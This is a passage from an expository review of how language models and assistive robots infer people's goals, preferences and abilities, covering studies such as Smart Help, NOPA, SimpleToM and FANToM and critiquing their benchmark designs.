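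*Strategizing with AI* (2025) used this game to compare models with the participants in earlier experiments. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they expected too much logic from their opponents. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise finds that larger models pick lower numbers and that, beyond some size, their reasoning moves towards 0 and away from how people play. A low number doesn't prove that a model expects clever opponents, because the model may have worked out the textbook answer without considering them.

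Other recent studies look at what models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble had a higher expected value than the alternative, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. The figures for the older GPT-4o mini were 83% and 54%. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5.2 gambled only 28% of the time, so it was still somewhat risk-averse.

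Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that all 12 of their models chose the premium version of a product more often when the prompt presented it as a treat or an upgrade than as a routine purchase. In people, such framing is supposed to make quality matter more and price matter less, but only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes. A model can therefore make human-like choices without weighing quality and price as people do, and its own choices don't reliably show what it would predict about others.

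### Ruth buys the dearer honey

Suppose Ruth buys two small jars of honey every week for a total of £8, when one large jar holds the same amount of the same honey for £6. She may like small jars, or she may have misread the prices. Let the prior probability that she likes small jars be 0.2, and suppose that if she does, their convenience is worth £4 a week to her. Since the small jars cost £2 more, buying them leaves her £2 a week better off than buying the large one if she likes them, and £2 worse off if she doesn't care about the size.

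An observer who assumes that Ruth never makes mistakes will conclude from one purchase that she likes small jars. An observer who allows for random slips can use the noisy rationality rule, which with κ = 2 has Ruth buying the option that is better for her with probability 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27. A more careful observer also considers a lasting mistake. If Ruth doesn't care about size, there is a 30% chance that she has misread the label and will keep believing the small jars are £2 cheaper until somebody corrects her.

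| What the observer allows for | Probability that she likes small jars, after one week | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random slips | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Random slips and a lasting misreading | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Random slips rarely happen four weeks in a row, so an observer who allows only for slips ends up almost certain that Ruth likes small jars. A misreading would produce the same purchase every week, so the careful observer, who allows for one, never puts the probability above 0.45. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an observer can't tell from her purchases alone which of these assumptions is right.

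Telling Ruth the prices gives the observer better evidence than watching her shop for another month. If she buys the large jar the following week, the careful observer's estimated probability that she likes small jars falls from 0.44 to 0.23. If she buys the small ones again, the probability rises to 0.68.

If Ruth did misread the label, Weiner's question comes up again. She may be bad at arithmetic, she may not have bothered to compare, or the shop may print its prices confusingly. Uneven priors about these causes also distort what an observer infers about her tastes. Suppose an observer assumes a 10% chance of misreading for customers from one group and 50% for those from another. After the same four purchases, the observer would put the probability that a customer likes small jars at 0.68 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. An assistant with these priors would keep ordering small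 jars for a customer from the first group and recommend the large jar to one from the second.

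## Assistants that must infer both goal and competence

If a household robot thinks Ruth doesn't want the honey when she actually can't reach it, it won't help her. If it makes the reverse mistake, it will keep bringing her honey she doesn't want. It can also correctly infer that she wants the honey but underestimate her reach, and fetch a jar she would rather have got herself.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, trained a simulated household robot to help without taking over. They argue that doing everything for elderly or disabled people can hurt their self-esteem and deprive them of practice. The robot must estimate a person's goal and competence together, and help only with the steps the person can't manage.

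### Six numbers for competence

The simulated person works in a kitchen on one of three tasks: cooking a potato in the microwave, making coffee or putting food away. Each task consists of a series of goals, such as getting the potato, opening the microwave and putting the potato in. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe the person's competence:

η = (reach, strength, opening, closing, switching on, switching off)

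These numbers determine which actions succeed. A potato weighs 0.18 and a loaf of bread 0.7, so a person with a strength of 0.5 can lift the potato but not the bread. An action that depends on one of the last four numbers fails if that number is below 0.5. There are seven types of person. One scores 1 on everything, and each of the others has a single limitation, which varies in severity during training and is most severe during testing.

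The helper receives symbolic observations, which are lists of facts instead of pictures. They include where the visible objects are, whether the microwave is open or running, what the person last tried to do and whether it worked. They don't include the person's goal g or competence η, so the helper has to average over both:

P(help | observations) = Σ P(help | g, η, observations) × P(g, η | observations)

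An opponent-modelling network estimates the last term. (The name comes from research on games, and the person isn't an adversary.) The network condenses the last five time points into one summary of the person's competence and another of the current goal. Cao and colleagues trained it on 60,024 short recordings in which the person followed an expert plan while the helper acted at random. Each recording was labelled with the true goal and competence, which the network learned to predict. ToMnet, by contrast, was never given its agents' rewards or abilities.

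Cao and colleagues report 83.6% accuracy on what they describe as inferring goals, and give no separate figure for competence. In about 35% of the recordings, the goal is "None" because the helper never saw the person. These recordings would be easy to get right if the test included them.

A second network receives both summaries and decides how to help. It learns by reinforcement, earning 20 points for completing one of the person's goals and losing 30 if the person could have done it alone. It also loses 0.12 points for each step and 20 for an unfinished task. Cao and colleagues left out the 30-point penalty for most of the training, so that the helper could first learn to be useful. When they applied it from the start, the pair completed only 18% of tasks.

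### A microwave that won't open

In one of the published episodes, the person heads for the microwave with a potato but fails to open the door. A simplified calculation shows why this failure matters so much. Suppose the seven types of person are equally common. She has already lifted the potato, so she can't be the type with the lowest strength. Suppose the potato also lay high enough to rule out limited reach. Five types remain, each with a probability of 0.2. One is fully able, and the other four each lack one ability: opening, closing, switching on or switching off.

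If the helper opens the microwave, it gains 20 points if she couldn't have done so and loses 10 overall if she could. Before she tries, the probability that she can't is 0.2, so the expected score from helping is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, and the helper should wait. A person who can't open things always fails. Suppose other people fail 5% of the time for other reasons. If she tries and fails, the probability that she can't open the door rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.83, and the expected score from helping rises to about 15. Ignoring the cost of steps and unfinished tasks, helping has a positive expected score once the probability of inability passes one third.

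The failure could also be due to a lack of opportunity, because a running microwave won't open for anyone. The helper can check this, since its observations show whether the microwave is on.

The fully trained helper opened the microwave door and left the rest to the person, while a version trained without the penalty also switched the microwave off. Leaving the rest to the person made sense because nobody in this simulation has more than one limitation, so someone who can't open the microwave must be able to switch it off. That would be a poor inference about someone with arthritis, whose stiff hands may make both difficult.

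The scoring also does little to discourage unwanted help, because a helper that completes something outside the person's goals loses only the points for the steps it takes. After Ruth's first breakfast, the probability was 0.32 that she wanted the honey but couldn't reach it, and 0.03 that she wanted it and could reach it. Bringing it would have had an expected score of about 6 before the penalty for steps, even though she probably didn't want it.

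### What each inference contributed

Cao and colleagues tested the helpers in ten new kitchens with 14 combinations of task and limitation. They left out seven combinations in which the person could finish alone, so everyone in the test needed some help. The table's second column shows how much of the help was necessary, and the third shows how often the helper helped when the person needed it. The search-based helpers simulate sequences of actions before choosing one.

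| Helper | Tasks completed | Necessary help | Needed help given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| No model of the person | 26.7% | 14.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| Search, random goal | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Search, inferred goal | 17.8% | 26.6% | 32.8% |
| Search, inferred goal and hand-written rules | 27.4% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| Search, true goal | 59.3% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
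| Smart Help, first stage of training | 41.9% | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| The same without competence | 37.4% | 37.5% | 37.9% |
| Smart Help, both stages, no penalty | 48.8% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| Smart Help, full version | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.6% |

The second column doesn't match the published definition of necessary help. Under that definition, an episode scores zero if the task fails, so the figure should never exceed the percentage of tasks completed. It does for several helpers, including the full version, so Cao and colleagues must have calculated it differently.

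Removing the competence summary reduced tasks completed by 4.5 points and necessary help by 3.3. However, the helper without it finished slightly faster and earned a slightly higher average reward. Cao and colleagues made this comparison before introducing the 30-point penalty, when the helper had no incentive to hold back. Competence should matter most once the penalty applies, but they don't report results for a fully trained helper without the summary.

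The penalty itself raised the share of help that was necessary from 45.5% to 49.8%, and the helper still gave needed help about as often as before. This suggests that it became more selective, not just less active. But it may not have needed to estimate competence. Because the observations show whether each action worked, the helper could have learned to wait for an action to fail and then complete it. A helper that followed only that rule would have been a useful baseline.

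The version of Smart Help with no model of the person removed both goal and competence, along with the training on labelled recordings, and completed 26.7% of tasks. No version removed only the goal. The search-based helpers show the effect of the goal better, because nothing else changes between them. They completed 4.3% of tasks with a random goal, 17.8% with an inferred one and 59.3% with the true one.

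The helper that knew the true goal but had no information about competence also beat the full version of Smart Help on all three measures. This is likely because the simulated person gets stuck at the step she can't do, so her current goal is often the one she needs help with.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant might try to avoid guessing what people want by giving them as many options as possible. Researchers call this empowerment. For Ruth, it could mean moving everything from the top shelf to the counter. The assistant would need to know how far she can reach, but not whether she likes honey.

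Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, compared a version of this idea with a helper that infers goals. The tasks were household chores such as setting the table or stocking the fridge. NOPA's neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and an inverse planner discards those that don't fit what the person does next. The helper then looks for a useful subgoal e, such as putting a plate on the table:

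expected benefit = p(e) × max(L_person(e) − L_helper(e), 0)

Here p(e) is the share of proposed goals that include the subgoal, and each L is the number of steps the person or the helper would need. If half the proposals include the plate, and fetching it takes the person 20 steps and the helper 8, the expected benefit is 6 steps. NOPA then subtracts penalties for the helper's effort and for leaving things out of place. When NOPA is uncertain which table the person is setting, it can hand the plates to the person instead of choosing a table.

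NOPA does not account for differences in competence, because it predicts the person's steps with a planner that assumes full ability. The formula could account for them, though. If a plate were out of someone's reach, L_person would be very large, and fetching the plate would become the assistant's most valuable action.

At every step, the empowerment helper drew 20 goals at random and pursued the subgoal that appeared most often in the plans for them. It gave little speed-up (its score is shown only in a chart). A helper that knew the true goal reached a speed-up of 129%, meaning that the person took 2.29 times as long alone as with this helper. Puig and colleagues conclude that effective help requires inferring the goal as the person acts.

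The mix of goals helps explain the result. Of the 661 possible goals, 630 involve loading the dishwasher or stocking the fridge. If the helper drew evenly from all of them, the most common subgoal would rarely suit someone setting the table. The test was also unfavourable to empowerment, since the simulated people could already reach everything and had few options to gain. We can learn little from it about how the approach would work for someone with limited reach.

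### Newer assistants

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested MindZero, which trains small language models to infer what a person is doing without labelled goals, on the same kind of chores. The helper chose how to help using NOPA's method. MindZero's training raised the speed-up with Qwen3-4B from 2.3% to 19.1%, compared with 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. When the model could propose only one goal at a time, the speed-up fell to 10.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 129% in NOPA's test, where the helper knew the position of every object.

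In the grid world with the coloured blocks, MindZero's models gave speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave none, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept changing direction. However, MindZero's models had an advantage because their instructions stated that the person always picks up the nearer block first. Every simulated person pauses between moves when carrying a block, to represent its weight, so the helper has no differences in competence to infer. MindZero does not account for competence in either setting.

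In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) focus on when to help. They built on *MindPower* (2025), in which models watch a complete video before proposing how to help, and people outperform the models. In *MindHelper*, the robot watches events as they happen and has to step in at the right time or stay silent. It should help when a false belief hinders someone, or when behaviour such as repeated failure reveals an unstated goal.

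Most of the models erred by failing to help. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in only 10.6% of the episodes that called for it, though it stayed silent in 99.5% of the others. OneThinker never stepped in. MindClaw, the system that Zhang, Wan and colleagues designed for the task, scored 35.7% and 99.9% on the same two measures, but the person's task succeeded in only 14.4% of its episodes.

MindHelper's scenarios include wheelchair users and children, but the study describes them in one sentence and gives no separate scores for them. MindClaw's memory records where objects are and where each person thinks they are, but not what anyone can reach or lift. Repeated failure can prompt MindClaw to help, but it doesn't infer competence as a lasting trait. After fetching a cup from a high shelf for a child, it would have no record that the child can't reach that shelf.

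*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn people's preferences. A model receives three demonstrations and then a vague instruction, such as to prepare an apple. It must name the preference that applies, which may be option-level, such as where food belongs, or sequence-level, such as which job comes first. Working from video, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named 63% of option-level preferences and 52% of sequence-level ones. Without the demonstrations, it correctly named 32% and 14%.

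Interpreting the video is part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 92% and 78% when given an exact written record of the scenes and actions. It also got 82% of the option-level preferences right with no demonstrations, apparently from common sense about where things go. Inferring the preference was harder than acting on it. When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the option-level preference, its plans were almost identical to the correct ones.

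The study does not account for competence and treats every habit as a preference. Suppose a woman eats her potatoes cold because she can't open her microwave. A model that learned from her this way would infer that she likes them cold, and a robot using that model would keep serving them cold even though it could open the microwave for her.

### Simulated people who always try

Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, also require a helper to infer both goals and competence, but from pictures instead of lists of facts. Their simulated partners include a child who can reach up to 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user who can't pick things up from the floor, and a frail person with a sixth of normal strength. An action beyond a partner's limits can still succeed, with probability

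P(success) = exp(−δ/α) / β

where δ is how far the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. A single success therefore doesn't prove that the partner can do something reliably. Du and colleagues found that existing methods had difficulty making sense of a partner's behaviour from raw images.

Simulation makes these tests possible, because the researchers know exactly what each person wants and can do. But the simulated people in both studies follow expert or hand-written plans, and their limitations stay fixed. In Smart Help, the person also tries things that she can't do, which gives the helper a visible failure to learn from. A real person who has known for years that she can't open the microwave may never touch it. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* notes that when a robot doesn't take an action, the action may be impossible for it or just unnecessary. That study gives its helper the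 goal, but a household robot would also have to infer the goal, without a failed attempt to learn from.

Expert plans also leave out inability caused by memory loss. Someone with dementia may be strong enough to open the microwave but forget that the potato needs cooking. None of the six numbers represents this, and a helper trained only on expert plans might conclude that the person has a different goal. Competence can also change during the day, as when someone's hands are stiff only in the morning. Smart Help's estimate uses recent observations, so it could in principle follow such changes, but it wasn't trained on any.

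Trials with real people don't fill these gaps. In NOPA's trial with ten people, the helpers ranked in the same order as with simulated people. In MindZero's trial with 12 people, the trained Qwen3-4B gave a speed-up of 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 23.4%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants in both trials controlled on-screen characters, none of which had a disability. Cao and colleagues report no trial with people, so their 30-point penalty is only a guess at how unwelcome unnecessary help would be.

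That penalty also depends on a sharp line between able and unable. A person who scores 0.5 for opening counts as able, so a helper that opens the microwave for her loses points even if she might reasonably want help because opening it herself would hurt her hands.

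## Inference or shortcut: how well the results hold up

A system can pass many written tests by following a simple rule, just as the helper in Cao and colleagues' kitchens could have relied on waiting for failures. Only items on which the rule and a sound inference give different answers can show which one the system is using.

### Three rules that would pass a careless test

One shortcut is to assume that a person prefers whatever they end up with. ReAct and Reflexion seem to have made this mistake when Bob ended up eating Chinese food. A story can expose the mistake by pairing a free choice with a forced one. Suppose Ruth has honey and jam within reach on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody may have locked the honey away. When both are within reach, she takes her favorite 90% of the time, and the observer initially has no idea which one that is.

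| Monday, both within reach | Tuesday | Probability that she prefers honey |
|---|---|---|
| Takes honey | Takes jam, honey locked away | 0.90 |
| Takes honey | Takes jam, both within reach | 0.50 |
| Takes jam | Takes jam, honey locked away | 0.10 |

The rule gives "jam" in every row. The third row is a check for the opposite rule, that people want whatever they can't have, which happens to give the right answer in the first row.

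Another rule is that people take the nearest option. Two of the networks tested on BIB followed this rule in most preference trials, and in ContainerWorld it matches HumanToM 85% of the time. A pair of stories can detect it. Suppose butter stands beside Ruth's plate and is worth 2 to her, while honey is worth 5. If the honey is across the kitchen and the effort of fetching it reduces its value by 1, it is still worth 4, so she should choose honey. If it is in the cellar and the effort reduces its value by 4, it is worth only 1, so she should choose butter. The nearest-option rule predicts butter in both stories, and a rule that people always take their favourite predicts honey in both, so each rule gets only one of the two right.

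The third rule reacts to words such as "closed" or "unable". One control is to mention a locked door unrelated to the honey. Harder controls use ordinary sentences in which such words mislead. "Ruth can't stand honey" describes unwillingness despite the "can't", and "Ruth won't reach that shelf without a ladder" describes inability despite the "won't". A cupboard described as closed may open with a pull. A story can also include an obstacle without using any of these words, for example if Ruth has her arm in plaster and the honey jar has a tight screw lid. A system that relied on the words would treat her as able to open the jar.

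Test writers can turn these rules into short programs and score them as baselines before they test a model.

### Popcorn in a clear bag

Researchers have been altering stories about beliefs in this way for longer than stories about abilities. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of such false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

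In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original version still answered that she would believe the label. The same year, Shapira and colleagues published stress tests named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unintended cues. In one of their stories, an engineer finds a hard drive labelled as video, and her boss tells her that the drive contains audio and that she should ignore the label. Models failed altered items like this one, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that shallow heuristics could explain the models' earlier successes.

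Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss both sets of tests in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* and add some cautions. People also do worse on the altered stories, though their scores fall less than the models' do. The hard-drive story introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused.

These are old models, and the published stories may have entered training data since then. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote seven new stories based on Ullman's principles, with two questions each. Across the 14 questions, Claude averaged 50% without reasoning and 71% with it, and GPT-5 averaged 68%. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, but reversed its answer when asked why.

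Nearly every model failed on the same two of the seven stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the right answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, presumably because Adu would see the flower as he came in. Claude's answer fits the classic task better than this altered version. With only seven stories, though, two hard ones strongly affect the averages.

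The unaltered tasks are now too easy for the strongest models. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted a 2007 experiment on the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to let what they know affect what they expect of someone who doesn't know it. Across 1,350 trials with five model settings, GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the place where the uninformed character should look, and its own knowledge had no visible effect. GPT-4o's answers varied widely. The original experiment was published 18 years before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 may have learned the pattern from published accounts of it.

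### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories that leave out words such as "sees" and "thinks", which can signal to a model that beliefs matter. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is then asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

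The table shows accuracy for some of the 21 models. Guessing gives 50% on each question.

| Percentage correct | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

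Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what people know but struggle to apply it. The evidence that models struggle to apply this knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they can infer it. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Llama 3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8%, which suggests that the question is easy for a reason like this. The low scores on the other questions are more informative, because a model could have passed those too by assuming that nobody knows anything. GPT-5 often predicted that people would act on facts they had no way of knowing.

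Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer predicted that the neighbour would keep away from the snake, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about it. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgement. Even after a reminder that the buyer didn't know, it usually judged an innocent purchase unreasonable, perhaps because of how the purchase turned out.

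This matters for blame as well as prediction. Hosseini and colleagues stated in their stories whether a patient could have learned about a risk. In *SimpleToM*, the model has to notice without being told that nobody can see through a Pringles can. An assistant reading about Ruth's breakfast would likewise have to notice that the shelf was high.

*SimpleToM* has no matching story in which Mary has already looked inside the can. One wouldn't be hard to add, because annotators had already checked what each story's character would do if he or she knew.

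### Who was in the room

*FANToM* (2023) tests whether models can keep track of who knows what in a group conversation. One person leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person comes back. The model then answers several kinds of questions about what the others discussed, such as what one participant believes about it, which participants could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. The strictest score counts a set of questions only if the model correctly answers every one about people's knowledge, so a model can't pass by getting one kind of question right and contradicting itself on another.

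In 2023 the best model on this score, GPT-4, passed 12.3% of the sets, while graduate students passed 87.5%. An informal re-run in 2026 tested newer models on 174 of the 870 sets. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60%. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 is about 7 points, so its remaining gap to the graduate students is unlikely to be chance. Some of the rise may come from the marking, because a language model replaced the original automatic scoring.

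An all-or-nothing score makes small error rates look large. If a set had five questions and a model got each one right 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, it would pass only 66% of the sets. However, the models did better on questions that offered two possible beliefs than on questions that asked them to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on every form of question.

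The models also both overestimated and underestimated what characters knew. Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew a story Josue had told before Nathaniel joined the conversation. GPT-5.5 left Cash, who had been present, off a list of people who knew something because he hadn't said anything to confirm it. In at least one set, the official answer is doubtful. Collin greets Nina as Elena, and Elena had heard about his family's New Year tradition earlier. A model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows the tradition. The benchmark marks this wrong, but Collin seems to have mixed the two women up.

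No *FANToM* results were found for models released after these four. Even a perfect score would measure only how well a model tracks what people had the opportunity to learn.

### What the word "thinks" does

The most direct evidence of a word-based shortcut comes from *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* by Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026). They tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 192 versions of the false-belief test, 16 for each of 12 stories. In half of the versions the main character saw somebody move an object, and in the other half the character was away. The final sentence read either "X thinks the book is in the …" or "X goes to get the book from the …". The order in which the two places were mentioned also varied. A model's answer was the place to which it gave the higher probability.

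The table gives the results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data for these stories and found none.

| Percentage correct | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character was away, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Character was away, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Character saw the move, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
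| Character saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

A test with only the second row would misleadingly suggest that the 13-billion-parameter model does better than people, who got 83% of the false-belief questions right. In the fourth row, where the character had watched the move, the word "thinks" still led the model to name the old place in four cases out of five. If the model got credit only for answering both versions in a pair correctly, it could score at most 19% with "thinks".

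Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this effect to how people use the word "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often means that Bo didn't. A model trained on such sentences may learn that "thinks" signals a mistake. People show a similar but much weaker effect.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct. They calculated the average difference in activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of 11 stories, then added it while the model processed the twelfth. In the "goes to get" versions, this raised accuracy when the character had been away and lowered it when the character had seen the move. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. The word's effect on the answers is therefore causal, at least in this model.

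Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened the effect and training for reasoning strengthened it. This seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues, who found that reasoning made models more robust. However, de Haan and colleagues let the models reason before answering, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason.

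Words about ability and desire could hint at the outcome of a story. "Ruth tried to open the jar" suggests that she failed, and "Ruth wanted honey" suggests that she didn't get any. A model could draw the right conclusion from "tried" in most stories without considering what the character can do. A story in which Ruth tried and succeeded would control for this.

### Matching answers and matching methods

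Whether such failures show that models lack theory of mind depends partly on what "theory of mind" means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between inferring the same mental states from actions as people do and using the same method as people to infer them.

They use multiplication as a comparison, since a table of stored products gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in it but doesn't multiply. Most claims that models have theory of mind are based on answers that match people's, while most denials are based on evidence that models reach those answers by a different method. A claim and a denial can therefore both be correct about the same model.

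Hu, Sosa and Ullman favour the second standard. It is harder to apply, because two different functions can agree on every item in a test. Altered items help by extending the range of A, but a company may add each published item to its model's training data. The model then passes without changing its method, much as a multiplication table can gain one more product. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

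A standard between the two may be enough for a household assistant, which needn't reason about Ruth exactly as her neighbour does. But its estimate of what she wants has to change in the right direction when the shelf gets lower, she grows stronger or the honey moves to the cellar, including in kitchens not used in any test. Matching people's answers on a fixed list of stories doesn't guarantee this.

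Failures are also ambiguous, because a model that misjudges the transparent bag may understand beliefs but fail to connect "transparent" with seeing. Longer and stranger stories also test memory and attention. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest controls for these demands. For the bag, a control could be a separate question about whether Sam can see the popcorn. They also want people to be tested on the same items, rather than assumed to get everything right.

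*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* shows how much the answer format can affect scores. On HiToM, the test of beliefs about beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% with a list of possible answers and 69.1% without one. Without the list, Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in its reasoning mode but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% in its ordinary mode. According to the paper, the reasoning models did worse with the list because they looked for a justification for each option instead of working through the story.

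The same study found that o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3% as its reasoning effort increased, and concludes that long reasoning harms theory of mind. A limit on output length is another possible explanation. The researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) where they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished. The models also improved when the researchers stopped their reasoning early and made them answer, which fits either explanation.

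### Predicting Ruth or helping her

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that most of these tests, like most benchmarks, measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They do not measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others sensibly. Many open-source models predicted their partner's behavior well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner followed an extremely simple policy.

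The difference between predicting behavior and responding to it matters more for "can't" and "won't" than for most questions about other minds. A system could predict Ruth's breakfasts for a year without telling inability from unwillingness, but it couldn't respond correctly to both. A test that scores responses can therefore detect a confusion that a prediction test would miss.

Some newer models do better at acting on what others believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) had models plan actions that would give another agent a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people did, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 18 points lower than people, and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never succeeded. Riemer and colleagues' finding therefore seems partly to reflect the limits of the models they tested. Their point about benchmarks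 still holds, since GPT-5, despite its success at producing beliefs, scored 40% when asked whether the people in *SimpleToM*, who lacked a relevant belief, had acted reasonably.

Results for reasoning models are mixed across the wider literature. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) cites other work from 2025 in which reasoning models did worse than older models on theory-of-mind versions of cognitive science experiments.

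### Looking inside the models

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it reached them, so some researchers examine its internal activity. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from that activity. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers then give the model a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and use the probes to predict whether it is true and whether Noor believes it.

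Many parts of the network carried information about what was true. Most carried none about what Noor believed, but probes on a group in the middle layers recovered her belief more than 80% of the time. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the model's activity along the direction for false statements that the character believes. The share of stories in which Mistral-7B got both the seen and the unseen version right rose from 31% to 58%. A push in a random direction left it at 32%.

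This is good evidence that the model's answers about beliefs depend on something the probes can find. However, the direction may be tied only to phrases like "does not see", which is the difference between the two versions of Noor's story and the kind of cue that *SimpleToM* leaves out. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also recovered beliefs from models that process images as well as text.

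Steering can also improve a score without adding much ability. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to emotional processing, because probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active. But the benchmark normally offers two answers per question. If Chulo and Joshi kept that format, the steered model still scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the steering may only have weakened a bias towards the wrong answer.

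Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked whether a model acts on the information it holds. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, move through a 9-by-9 maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. The researchers also inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it made. They then measured

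gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

where both expectations use the model's own estimated beliefs and values. If the best move is worth 0.9 by these estimates and the model picks one worth 0.4, the gap is 0.5.

Before the model reasoned, probes recovered the state of the key and the door with 100% accuracy in situations they had not been trained on. When the model had to move without reasoning, the average gap over 3,194 decisions was 0.467. Reasoning reduced the gap to 0.268, but the probes recovered the model's position less precisely afterwards. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They conclude that the model often represents information about the state and its value more reliably than it acts on that information.

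The part about values is less secure than the part about states. The estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, so some of the gap may reflect poor estimates of what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues faced Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they had to infer values from behaviour that might not have followed from those values. Better evidence comes from a control, in which the same method recovered the best moves from the model's activity much more successfully than the moves the model made.

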